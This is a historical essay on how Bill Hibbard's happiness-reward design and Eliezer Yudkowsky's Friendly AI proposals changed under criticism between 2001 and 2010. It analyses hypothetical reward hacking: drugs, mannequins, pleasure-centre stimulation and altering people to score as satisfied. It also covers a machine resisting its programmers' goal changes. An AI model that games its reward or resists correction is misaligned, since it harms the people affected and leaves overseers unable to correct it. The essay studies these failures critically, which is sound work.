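# How early machine-ethics proposals answered their critics, 2000 to 2015

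## What was being proposed, and what counts as an answer to criticism

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act rightly when they make their own decisions. Isaac Asimov had given fictional robots their Three Laws by 1942, but detailed technical designs came much later. Between 2000 and 2015 a small number of people, some of them at universities, published proposals for what an artificial intelligence should aim at, or how it should work out what is right. Others attacked the proposals in papers, on mailing lists and personal web pages, and some of the designers changed their designs.

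Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, left the fullest record of such changes. In a 2001 column, he proposed rewarding intelligent machines for human happiness. In September 2012 he published a note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. His web index, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists both, along with the arguments from the years between.

### Utility, reward and labelled examples

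In these disputes, a utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible history or outcome. The agent, which is the program that chooses the actions, tries to make that number as high as it can. For a floor-sweeping robot, a programmer might assign 1 to every history in which the kitchen floor ends the day clean, 0.5 to those in which half of it does, and 0 to the rest.

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), wrote this down in a general form. At each time step the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. The history $h$ is the whole sequence so far, and the utility function $u$ turns $h$ into a number between 0 and 1. The agent also has a probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ for each observation that might follow an action. The value of a history is then

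$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_a v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao).$$

In words, the value is the utility now plus the discounted value of the best next action, and an action's value is an average over what might follow it. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. Suppose one plan yields a utility of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another yields nothing immediately and then 1 at each of the next two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first plan is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the agent chooses the second.

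In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to maximise a numerical reward over time. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, describe it as trial and error, with rewards and punishments following the agent's decisions. The robot's owner might press a button worth 1 whenever the floor looks clean, and the robot would gradually find the sweeping pattern that earns the most presses. In Hibbard's notation, this is a special case of maximising utility in which each observation includes a reward and $u(h)$ is the latest reward.

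The robot's score under that utility function depends on button presses, and the function does not refer to the floor. Whether presses go with clean floors depends on the owner, the button and the wiring. Much of the criticism in this period concerns this gap between the score and the intended result.

In supervised learning, a program learns to classify new cases from examples that people have labelled. A programmer might supply a thousand photographs of floors, each marked "clean" or "dirty", and the program learns to label new ones. It takes no actions and doesn't try to maximise anything in the kitchen. But a designer can combine the two methods by replacing the owner with the trained classifier, so that the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier outputs "clean". Hibbard's 2001 proposal was roughly like this, with human happiness in place of clean floors.

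### Two groups with little contact

One group consisted of university philosophers and computer scientists, many of whom met in autumn 2005 at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its abstract for the proceedings, AAAI wrote that earlier work on technology and ethics had mostly dealt with how people use machines, and that the time had come for "adding an ethical dimension to at least some machines".

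Designers usually stated duties, cases or rules for a program to reason from. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, use a division that dates from 2005: top-down designs start from an ethical theory, bottom-up designs learn from data, and hybrids do some of both. The symposium papers were mostly top-down. Hibbard complained in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper on implementation used logic except Marcello Guarini's, which applied supervised learning to ethics with a neural network. He was probably overstating this a little, because judging by the titles in the AAAI (2005) contents list, one of the nineteen papers concerned statistics and another a mobile robot built on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being.

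This group made its case in the usual academic venues. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) appeared in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, and *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) appeared in AAAI's *AI Magazine*.

The other group gathered around artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute dates from July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its research fellow, had already started a mailing list called SL4, for "Shock Level Four". The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. A participant's memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes SL4 as a list for people who had split from an older one, Extropians, because they wanted to talk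 coherently about the most startling future technologies.

Publication in this field was improvised at first. According to the *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, the earliest two designs were Hibbard's, a three-page article in a newsletter for computer-graphics specialists, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute published itself on its website. More conventional outlets came late, with the first AGI conference in March 2008 and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* running by 2009. In February 2009, Yudkowsky's blog posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a community site that, according to the *History of Less Wrong*, drew some of its users from SL4.

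The groups also had different machines in mind. According to Shulman (2009), academic machine ethics typically dealt with agents somewhere between the programs of the day and human beings. It assumed that people would improve these agents gradually and that the agents would live in a human society. The AGI circle worried about machines at or above the human level, for which those assumptions may fail. An objection that was serious for one group could therefore matter little to the other. For example, the objection that a machine might outwit the people who supply its reward is serious for a superintelligence but barely applies to a program that reminds patients to take their pills.

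Academic machine ethicists and writers on superintelligence occasionally engaged with each other. Hibbard submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* to the 2005 symposium, whose organisers rejected it but offered him a poster and a short abstract. He answered that logic in a truly intelligent mind develops from learning, so ethical rules written directly in logic are liable to be overridden by what the machine learns about the world. Later, Muehlhauser and Helm, writing from the Singularity Institute's side, adopted the academics' term "machine ethics" in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. The two groups still remained distant. When Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines in 2020, they left "Friendly AI" out of their search terms as purely theoretical, and a footnote credits Yudkowsky's phrase to "Yampolsky".

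### What a mailing-list post is worth

Where a post and a paper disagree about what a design is, the paper should count for more. Someone who puts a design into a paper has usually had months to think about it and expects readers to hold him to it, whereas someone on SL4 could answer an objection within hours, with no referee, and abandon the point the next day. Hibbard wanted his own work treated this way, and in a message of 5 June 2006 to SL4 and three other lists he asked Yudkowsky not to criticise old ideas that newer ones had superseded "in my publications".

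Posts are better evidence than papers about timing, because they carry a date and time and often quote the message they answer. They can therefore establish that an author had seen an objection by a certain day, which a paper's reference list seldom shows. A history of this period also cannot exclude all work that was not peer reviewed, because that would leave out *Creating Friendly AI*, and with it one side of the longest dispute.

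### Five kinds of answer

Suppose a designer proposes to reward the sweeping robot whenever its camera detects no dirt, and a critic points out that the robot could earn the same reward by covering the lens. The designer can respond in five ways.

| Kind of answer | What the designer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Denies that the objection holds | "The robot has no arm and cannot reach its lens." |
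| Clarification | Says that the critic has misread the design | "I meant a camera on the ceiling, not one on the robot." |
| Repair | Changes a part and keeps the rest | "The robot now earns nothing while the lens is dark." |
| Replacement | Gives up the design for another | "No more rewards: the robot will follow a fixed timetable." |
| Admission | States that the objection was right | "Yes, it would cover the lens. I was wrong." |

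None of these answers is good in itself. If the robot really has no arm, the designer is right to reject the criticism, and rebuilding the machine to please the critic would be wasted effort.

A reply is a clarification only if the original text supports it. If the original proposal never mentions the ceiling camera, a designer who adds it in reply has made a repair, even if they call it a clarification. Repair and replacement can also be hard to tell apart, and the most useful test is whether the source of the machine's goal has changed. Adding a second camera is a repair because the goal still comes from the reward, whereas abolishing the reward replaces the design.

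An admission may come with any change to a proposal or with none, and a designer may also replace a design without conceding the criticism. Hibbard did the latter in his messages of June 2006. On 5 June he told Yudkowsky that the criticism conflated his idea with someone else's, which is clarification, and that he had "moved beyond" the idea, which is replacement. Two days later Hibbard (2006) went further and wrote that "I repudiate supervised learning of hard-wired values". He was disowning part of his 2001 design, but this should not be counted as an admission, because he was not saying that Yudkowsky's objection to it had been right.

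### Did the criticism cause the change?

An author may change a design after criticism for some other reason, so the best evidence that the criticism prompted the change is the author's own word. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard considered an agent whose utility is the average satisfaction of all the people in its environment, and saw that it would gain by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He compared this with a problem that Daniel Dewey had described in 2011 for reinforcement learners, then changed the formula so that the agent scores future outcomes by the values people held when it was created. Hibbard named Dewey in explaining the problem, but Dewey had written about a different kind of agent, and Hibbard himself applied the objection to his own design.

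Without such a statement, one can check whether the new design removes the fault the critic named. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that the Singularity Institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard for them. By 2005 the institute had a newer theory, and Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, granted that this ambiguity was gone, though he thought the theory still discounted politics. The more specific the fault, the stronger the evidence that its removal was a response to the critic. Even so, Yudkowsky may have dropped the vague terms because somebody else had complained, or because he disliked them himself.

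Sometimes the only evidence that a criticism changed a proposal is the order of events. Hibbard argued with members of SL4 in the spring of 2003, and in a 2004 paper he favoured machines that keep learning to recognise human happiness over machines with a fixed recogniser. The argument may have influenced him, but the reason he gave in the paper was "the changing nature of our world", and that passage does not mention a critic. Such evidence shows only that the change came after the criticism.

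### Who kept the record

A handful of people wrote most of what survives, so percentages of objections accepted or refused would mean very little. Journals publish finished papers, but the arguments with referees that shaped them are usually lost. Mailing-list archives include the arguments, though not always word for word. For example, in a copy of SL4 that a program generated in 2013, Yudkowsky's message *Re: supergoal stability*, dated May 2002, ends with the web address intelligence.org. In his notice of an SL4 chat from February 2002, archived that same year, the address is singinst.org. A person or script evidently updated the signature later. The change is harmless, but it means the 2013 copy is not exactly what he sent.

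A missing reply is also hard to interpret. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long criticism of the institute. He included a comment from its director, Luke Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft and said the complaints were generally either correct, or incorrect but not yet addressed "in clear argumentative writing". By his account, then, the lack of a clear written answer did not mean that the institute accepted an objection.

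The most convenient collection of the Hibbard–Yudkowsky dispute is on Hibbard's website, and his presentation isn't neutral. On his page about the 2003 debate, he links to chosen replies, leaves the rest to the SL4 archive, and accuses the institute of "contempt for the democratic process". He also cut parts of one message by Yudkowsky (2003), marking the cuts with ellipses. For the 2006 debate, Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* lists three rounds of his own feedback and two replies from Yudkowsky, ending with an item by Hibbard.

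But Hibbard also kept unflattering material, including papers that conferences rejected and the 2012 note on his error. The SL4 list was no more neutral, since Yudkowsky had started it and in 2002 described it as a moderated "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one. In December 2012, three months after publishing the note, Hibbard became a research associate of the institute he had been criticising since 2003, so anything he wrote about the dispute after that came from a colleague.

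## 2001 to 2006: rewarding a machine for human happiness

Hibbard (2001) set out his design in *Super-intelligent Machines*, published in a column that normally dealt with visualization. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. They would run on the internet's servers, and each might have close relationships with billions of people, who would understand it about as well as pets understand their owners. Nobody could check every thought such a machine had, so the important question was what it would want. Hibbard answered that it should love all humans unconditionally, and he proposed to instill that love through rewards.

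### The 2001 design

Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this ability into much more intelligent machines as an "innate" emotion, so that human happiness would serve as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. These machines would then learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs already tried to predict share prices, and the predictions would also count as reward. Hibbard was willing to add predictions of health and wealth.

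If $o_t$ is what the machine observes of people at time $t$, and $c$ is the recogniser from the first stage, the basic reward is

$$r_t = c(o_t),$$

where $c$ never changes once the engineers have installed it. Prediction matters because the action that produces the most smiles today may not produce the most next year. A machine choosing between a funfair and a clinic needs some estimate of how people will be doing when the fair has left town.

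Hibbard also argued that the machine should have no values that serve its own interests, because people could never sort out a conflict between its interests and theirs. It shouldn't even want human company, since some people prefer to be alone, though it might be rewarded when people wanted to be with it. He warned against having it maximise average happiness, because that might reinforce behaviour that kills unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed.

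### Why he preferred reward to laws

Asimov's laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The robot must also obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and that somebody has to judge how they apply. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, a paper from about the same time, Hibbard asked who the judge would be. The laws would be no safeguard if machines judged their own cases, and the number and complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges.

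He compared the laws to an expert system, a program that tries to act intelligently by following a fixed list of rules, and thought both fail because the world is too complicated for any such list. He also worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A machine that wants people to be happy has no reason to look for loopholes in a rule that protects them. On this view, a mind learns judgement, so the designer's job is to choose the rewards that guide the learning.

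This is a good argument against a short list of laws, but a trained recogniser can also have loopholes. If $c$ gives a high score to something other than a happy person, a machine that maximises the score may produce that thing instead. Hibbard's critics soon began suggesting examples of what such a machine might produce.

### Drugs and mannequins

The argument on SL4 began in December 2002. Yudkowsky claimed that a machine run on reward and punishment would remove the parts that reward and punish it once it could rewrite itself. He reasoned that those parts work by changing the machine's goals, and that any such change is a loss by the standard of its current goals. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky must be imagining a crude learner with no simulation model, an internal model of the world used to work out what caused a reward and what the learner's next actions will lead to. Yudkowsky answered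 the same day that he had assumed such a model and didn't see how it changed anything. He also asked Hibbard what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from a philosophical error by its programmers.

The simulation model remained Hibbard's main defence. On 11 May 2003, Hibbard used it to explain how a simple reward could lead to more complex values. Babies love their mothers because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and they connect these simple values to many others as they learn about the world. Hibbard argued that a machine that began with simple measures of human happiness would similarly build a model of what makes people happy over the long term.

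Three days later, Durant Schoon, another participant, asked Hibbard why this elaboration would happen, and why it would happen "in the right way and for the right reasons". He suggested that a machine that took its goal literally might invade everyone with "bliss-bots", microscopic devices that act on the brain's serotonin. Hibbard answered that brain chemicals give only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this. He said that calling reasons "right" was a value judgement, and that a machine can judge values only by base values that are already part of it. He thought that rewarding the machine for human happiness would also keep people "in the loop", because it would have no motive to design a successor that left them out.

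A more famous version of the objection arose from an argument about government regulation. Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule. On 29 May Hibbard proposed requiring any learning machine faster than perhaps $10^{15}$ operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial reward. An algorithm trained by "human behavior experts" would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

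Yudkowsky replied that "euphoride", an imaginary euphoria drug, would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight. Hibbard answered the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a tight loop between stimulus and response, which "has nothing to do with intelligence". He argued that an intelligent mind would learn to equate happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction, among other things. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, yet his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

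Part of this reply fairly clarifies how the proposal would treat the drug. The 2001 column already rewarded predicted future happiness, and *Emotions Versus Laws* had machines balancing immediate gratification against the best long-term happiness. A drug that wore off or ruined lives would therefore score badly, but a permanent one without side effects would not, and Yudkowsky presumably meant euphoride to be the second kind.

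Hibbard rejects the mannequin objection, but I think his reply is weak. A better model of the world helps the machine predict which actions will earn reward. If dolls score as happy people, a machine with a better model will discover this sooner. Hibbard wouldn't swap his wife for a doll because he already cares about her and not only about the sound of her voice, but Schoon had asked how a machine that starts with only the sound would come to care about the person.

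Hibbard made a better counterattack when he pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument works against any "grounded" value, meaning one defined by something that sensors can detect. In his view, the Singularity Institute escaped the argument only by leaving its own main goal ungrounded, which let designers interpret that goal however they liked. This was a difficulty for the institute, but it doesn't make a grounded goal safe.

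### 2004: the recogniser keeps learning

In the autumn of 2004, Hibbard, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, gave up the frozen recogniser. The machine would now contain two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the first set currently recognises it. The reward becomes

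$$r_t = c_t(o_t),$$

where the subscript on $c$ shows that the recogniser itself changes over time.

Suppose that in fifty years people communicate mostly through brain implants and rarely smile. A recogniser frozen in 2001 would classify them as unhappy, and the machine would try to make them smile again. In the 2004 version, people could correct the recogniser as their habits changed. This is a repair because one part is new, but the machine's goal still comes from a reward for recognised happiness.

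The paper also proposed that powerful machines weight long-term happiness heavily, to avoid "degenerate behaviors" that bring immediate pleasure and later misery. Hibbard thought they should probably weight unhappiness more than happiness, and perhaps keep counting people after death at the most unhappy value. Only human happiness and unhappiness were to reinforce the machine's actions in the world, but its internal processes could be rewarded for accurate prediction, which would teach it the simulation model.

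In June 2006, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he saw "no relevant difference" between the new version and the old one. The new version required human agreement as well as human happiness, but Yudkowsky argued that agreement can be faked too. His example, in a later message to Hibbard, was a mass of molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard rejected this, arguing that people constantly rely on agreeing with one another about what words cover, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do if it is rewarded for doing so.

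Yudkowsky was too dismissive of the revision, since a recogniser that people can correct is better than one they can't. But he was right that the reward still depends on a signal, which the machine might produce by some other means. The arrangement also gives the processes that choose actions an incentive to influence what the recogniser learns. If they judge the future by today's recogniser, they gain by stopping the relearning, much as Yudkowsky had argued in December 2002. If they seek only a high reward later on, they gain by leading people towards an idea of happiness that is easy to satisfy.

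### 2005: life satisfaction

In the paper he submitted to the machine-ethics symposium, Hibbard revised his proposal so that the machine would recognise and value people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He considered designing a formula for well-being but decided that letting people express their own well-being would better respect human freedom. To support the change, he cited Viktor Frankl's "paradox of hedonism", which holds that people who strive for pleasure fail to find happiness, while those with a purpose outside their own pleasure find it. In Hibbard's terms, the pleasure-seekers weight short-term reward too heavily and have a poor model of what will make them happy.

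This is another repair, and it fits the drug objection well. It is harder to tell whether the objection prompted the change, because Hibbard justified it by citing Frankl and research on well-being, not anything Schoon or Yudkowsky had written.

He did mention his critics when he discussed the mannequins, which had by now become "smiling dolls". He wrote that the objection assumes people can recognise humans and their happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine can, "which is absurd". He added that machines must constantly relearn their classifications, as people do. In 2004 he had justified relearning by saying that the world changes, and now he used it as part of his answer to the critics. This makes it a little more likely that the 2003 argument had influenced the design, though he still didn't concede the point.

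Hibbard also considered how to balance one person's happiness against another's. He drew on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people ignorant of their own place in society would choose to distribute wealth to benefit the worst off. Hibbard proposed that machines should likewise try to maximise the happiness of the least happy, but he saw that one inconsolable person might then absorb all the machine's efforts. He said that designers should avoid this distortion but did not explain how, and he hoped that a superintelligence could console everyone.

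### The six conditions

By June 2006, Yudkowsky had drafted a book chapter that quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a machine rewarded for human happiness would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard asked him to argue against a stronger version of the proposal and listed six conditions for it, most of which predated their dispute.

| Condition | Purpose | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|
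| 1. The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning | To keep up as humans evolve, perhaps into superintelligences themselves | 2004 paper |
| 2. It values people after death at the most unhappy value | To remove a motive for killing unhappy people | 2004 paper |
| 3. It combines people's happiness by averaging or something similar | To avoid a motive for simply raising or lowering the number of people | The 2001 column warned against maximising an average |
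| 4. It weights unhappiness more strongly than happiness | To direct its efforts to unhappy people | 2004 paper; the mother in the 2001 column |
| 5. It models every human and what makes each happy in the long term | To look beyond immediate pleasure | Messages of May 2003 |
| 6. It models how people interact and how this affects each one's happiness | To handle effects that pass from person to person | The 2001 column, as an ability such machines would have |

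The second condition explains how Hibbard could return to averaging after warning against it. Suppose five people's happiness is scored from −1 to 1. Four are at 0.5 and the fifth is at −0.6, so the average is 0.28. If the machine kills the fifth person and stops counting him, the average rises to 0.5. If he still counts after death, at −1, killing him lowers the average to 0.2.

The third condition is less secure, because a machine that maximises an average can still gain by manufacturing very happy people, or anything that its recogniser classifies as very happy people. Doubling a population without changing the mix of happy and unhappy people leaves the average unchanged, as Hibbard intended, but adding a sixth person at 1 raises the average in the example from 0.28 to 0.4.

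Yudkowsky called the list "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and offered only one correction. He preferred to say that a machine must "classify in the same way humans do", because saying that it "recognises" happiness suggests that the right answer is there in the data. Hibbard agreed that this wording was better. He still denied that reward for happiness had to end badly, but in his reply of 15 June he wrote, "I would intervene if someone wanted to use my 2001 paper" to build a superintelligence. He considered his newer ideas more likely to be friendly, and thought that no design could come with a proof.

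### Powell and the pleasure centres

Robin Lee Powell attacked the stronger version. On 7 June he asked whether Hibbard had read *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about an all-powerful computer, and wrote that a machine that finds people's pleasure centres and leaves them switched on would immediately defeat the six conditions. Hibbard referred him to the 2005 paper and its distinction between pleasure and life satisfaction. Powell read the relevant paragraphs but did not change his mind. He said that leaving the pleasure centres on was long-term life satisfaction, and that if it wasn't, the machine could use the "satisfaction centers" instead.

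Hibbard's answer of 8 June was better than the one he had given Yudkowsky in 2003. He argued that most people would describe someone as satisfied with life if that person was active, had love and meaningful work, and held curious conversations, but not if their pleasure centres were permanently on. The machine would understand this too. Powell could see that nobody would want the treatment, so Hibbard asked why a machine with an equally good model of people would impose it on them.

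Powell replied that he cared "about what people say they want," whereas the machine cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard answered that the machine would take what people say into account, because it is an important part of how they express their emotions. When Powell objected that no patch could make happiness enough, Hibbard said that extreme sympathy and liking, filtered through dealings with people, would produce a moral system of its own. He was open to the idea that a superintelligence might need other motives.

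Hibbard rejected the objection, and he had a reasonable case against Powell's literal example. A recogniser that has learned what people mean by a good life should give a low score to a room of ecstatic patients who never move. Powell's more general point still holds, because in this design a person's refusal matters only as evidence of unhappiness. A machine could predict that people would hate a procedure today and still carry it out if it expected them to be recognisably satisfied for decades afterwards.

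### Does any revision remove the incentive to change people?

The last version, published in January 2008 as *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008), turned the design into a bargain. Any machine, or any enhanced or uploaded human, that was to become far more intelligent than ordinary people would have to care in return about the "long-term life satisfaction" of every other intelligent mind. Agreement with "the general human consensus" would reinforce the recogniser's learning, and Hibbard kept the heavy weight on the long term, the extra weight on unhappiness and the value assigned to death. The new version made clearer who was bound by the design and whose satisfaction counted, but left the method of reward almost unchanged.

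The following example uses invented numbers to show what the revisions achieve. It compares three things a machine might do for one person. Each year the recogniser scores the person between −1 and 1, and the machine adds up the scores, discounting each later year by a further factor of $\gamma$.

| Plan | Yearly scores | Total with $\gamma = 0.1$ | Total with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a drug that wears off and ruins the person's life | 1, then −1 every year | 0.89 | −8 |
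| Help the person live an ordinary good life | 0.5 every year | 0.56 | 5 |
| Alter the person to be more easily satisfied | 0.7 every year | 0.78 | 7 |

The short-sighted machine chooses the drug. Weighting the long term heavily, as Hibbard proposed in 2004, makes the drug the worst plan, but the machine then alters the person, because 0.7 a year is more than 0.5 a year at any discount. If the person hates the idea and scores −1 in the first year, the total with $\gamma = 0.9$ is still 5.3, compared with 5 for the plan that yields 0.5 a year. Weighting the long term more heavily also makes a temporary protest easier to outweigh.

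Replacing pleasure with life satisfaction limits the kinds of alteration that earn the machine a reward. The altered person must have friends, do meaningful work and say that life is good, but someone whose ambitions had been quietly lowered could meet all these requirements. Relearning doesn't help much, because the altered people are among those whose agreement trains the recogniser. Counting the dead as maximally unhappy removes the reward for killing unhappy people, but the extra weight on unhappiness increases the reward for altering them. In the example of five people, raising the fifth from −0.6 to 0.5 adds 1.1 to the total, or 1.7 if unhappiness counts double.

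None of the versions penalizes a machine for changing a person, and Hibbard didn't regard such change as a fault in itself. In May 2003 he hoped that machines would learn that tolerant people are happier and would promote tolerance. In the 2005 paper, the machines would work to reduce xenophobia. The 2001 column had gone further. In it, Hibbard expected people who moved their minds into machines to unlearn their selfish emotions under "constant and irresistible negative reinforcement" from the hard-wired love. He may have pictured education for ordinary humans, but the reward formula gives a tolerant person the same score whether argument or surgery made them tolerant.

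The machine's incentive to modify people to make them easier to satisfy therefore survived every revision from 2004 to 2008. Schoon's bliss-bots and Powell's pleasure centres were both crude examples of this incentive, and Hibbard answered those specific examples by explaining why a drug or an electrode wouldn't count as real happiness. He acknowledged the general fault in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, September 2012).

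## 2001 to 2010: Yudkowsky's two designs for a friendly AI

Yudkowsky, Hibbard's most persistent critic, also had to defend his own designs. When he raised the mannequin objection in 2003, he had already published a book-length plan for a machine that would benefit people. In 2004 he wrote a second proposal, about what such a machine should aim at. He eventually disowned nearly all of the first proposal, and began revising the second within two days of writing it.

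Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, assumed that the programmers would make mistakes. He wanted a machine that helped people and did not harm them, even after it had become far more intelligent than them. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on the machine staying limited or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail as the machine improved. The machine therefore had to let people correct its goals and have its own reason for letting them.

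### Goals that might be wrong

In December 2002, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a simple goal-seeking machine has no reason to let its programmers change its goals, because it counts any such change as a loss. If it has three goals and the programmers try to delete the third, it will stop them, however foolish that goal is, because its future self would pursue only two of the three things it now wants.

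Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the goal a hypothesis. The machine would have one ultimate goal, "Friendliness", and would want everything else, including its own improvement, only as a means to that. But it would treat its current description of Friendliness as an estimate of something outside itself. He called this "external reference semantics" and compared it with two simpler arrangements:

- A machine that aims to satisfy whatever it has stored under the word "Friendliness" can replace the entry with something easier, which is a form of wireheading.
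- A machine that aims at one fixed description has no motive to do that, but it will also resist the programmers when they try to improve the description.

A machine that treats the description as an estimate avoids both faults, because rewriting an estimate doesn't change the thing it estimates. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. In most decisions the doubt about the description affects every option equally and cancels out. But when one option would cut the machine off from further information about Friendliness, for example by silencing the programmers, the doubt gives the machine a reason to let them keep talking.

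### What the programmers say is evidence

The machine would learn about Friendliness mainly from what its programmers typed, and it would treat their statements as evidence. In Yudkowsky's worked example, which uses invented numbers, the machine is 90% sure that some action X is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds:

| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing |
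|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer types "unFriendly", only 9,009 worlds remain possible, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. The increase is this large mainly because X is Friendly in only 9 of the remaining worlds. That number is small because the machine assigns a low probability to a programmer condemning a Friendly action by mistake. If the programmer says nothing, the probability that X is Friendly rises from 90% to about 95%.

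Yudkowsky saw that this trust was partly circular, since the machine trusts its programmers because they have told it that they are reliable. He thought this was tolerable because the machine could test their reliability. But if the machine started with some reason to think their statements were worthless, their reassurances might never persuade it otherwise.

He also wanted the machine to recover if the programmers had designed its whole goal system badly. For this he proposed "causal validity semantics", in which the machine traces its goals back through the programmers' keystrokes to what they were trying to build. Someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" replaces the q with an i, because they never intended the q. The machine should likewise correct a programming slip, a memory error or a bad design to match what the programmers intended.

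Yudkowsky illustrated the need for all this with four short dialogues, each beginning with a programmer telling a machine to love its mommy and daddy. The first machine decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and sees no reason to change its goal. The second has been patched to maximise the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, so it proposes to rewire his brain. The third accepts correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth, which also has ethical rules and practice at catching its own errors, checks with the programmer first. The second dialogue describes the incentive that remained in every revision of Hibbard's design up to 2008, and he published it the same year as Hibbard's first column.

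Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own design faced a similar danger. Unless the programmers defined the system very carefully, its goals would become stand-ins for whatever signals could adjust them. He warned that "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." A machine that learned about Friendliness from a keyboard might end up pursuing certain keystrokes. For the design to work, the machine had to care about what the keystrokes conveyed about Friendliness, and Yudkowsky had described that behaviour without specifying how to program it. He was still confident in June 2002, when he told the SL4 mailing list that he had set out to find a strategy that would always work, "despite anything I could imagine throwing at it".

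### Hibbard's four objections

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard published four objections to the Singularity Institute's guidelines, which summarised the book's recommendations. Yudkowsky replied shortly after midnight, conceding parts of two objections and rejecting the other two.

Yudkowsky's first concession was that the guidelines left their value words undefined. He wrote that "CFAI is confessedly incomplete", using the book's initials. He said a finished theory would refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the machine's sensors, and computations that it knows how to perform. But Hibbard was mainly worried that rich organisations would define the words to suit themselves, and Yudkowsky made no concession on this point. He thought that nobody could make an unwilling builder produce a Friendly AI, however precise the guidelines were.

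Hibbard also pointed out that the machine would have to be superintelligent before it could work out what Friendliness was, because it had to know most people well enough to separate what all humans share from what belongs to individual personality. He asked what values would guide it until then. Yudkowsky answered that a young machine shouldn't be acting in the world at all, and that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said. But he agreed that the theory would remain unfinished until someone specified how to teach the machine.

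Yudkowsky flatly rejected the political objection. Hibbard expected corporations to build machines that valued profit and governments to build machines that valued military power, so he wanted a public movement and a regulator to restrain them. Yudkowsky replied, "There is nothing to fight over." He thought anyone who tried to give a superintelligence such petty goals would understand too little to succeed and would destroy the world by accident. He also found it hard to believe that a person capable of mastering the art would use it for something "so small and mean". That is a guess about character, and history supports Hibbard's warning against trusting the good intentions of individuals.

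Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose praise Yudkowsky had printed at the front of his book, joined the argument later that month. In a passage that Hibbard quoted as a good starting point, Goertzel identified the main division as one between people who expected a "hard takeoff" and people who expected a soft one, a disagreement that neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard could settle by improving his design. In a hard takeoff, one system improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses all others. The first successful project then determines the outcome, and a regulator may never get a chance to act. If progress is gradual, many organisations will own powerful machines, and what those owners want will matter a great deal.

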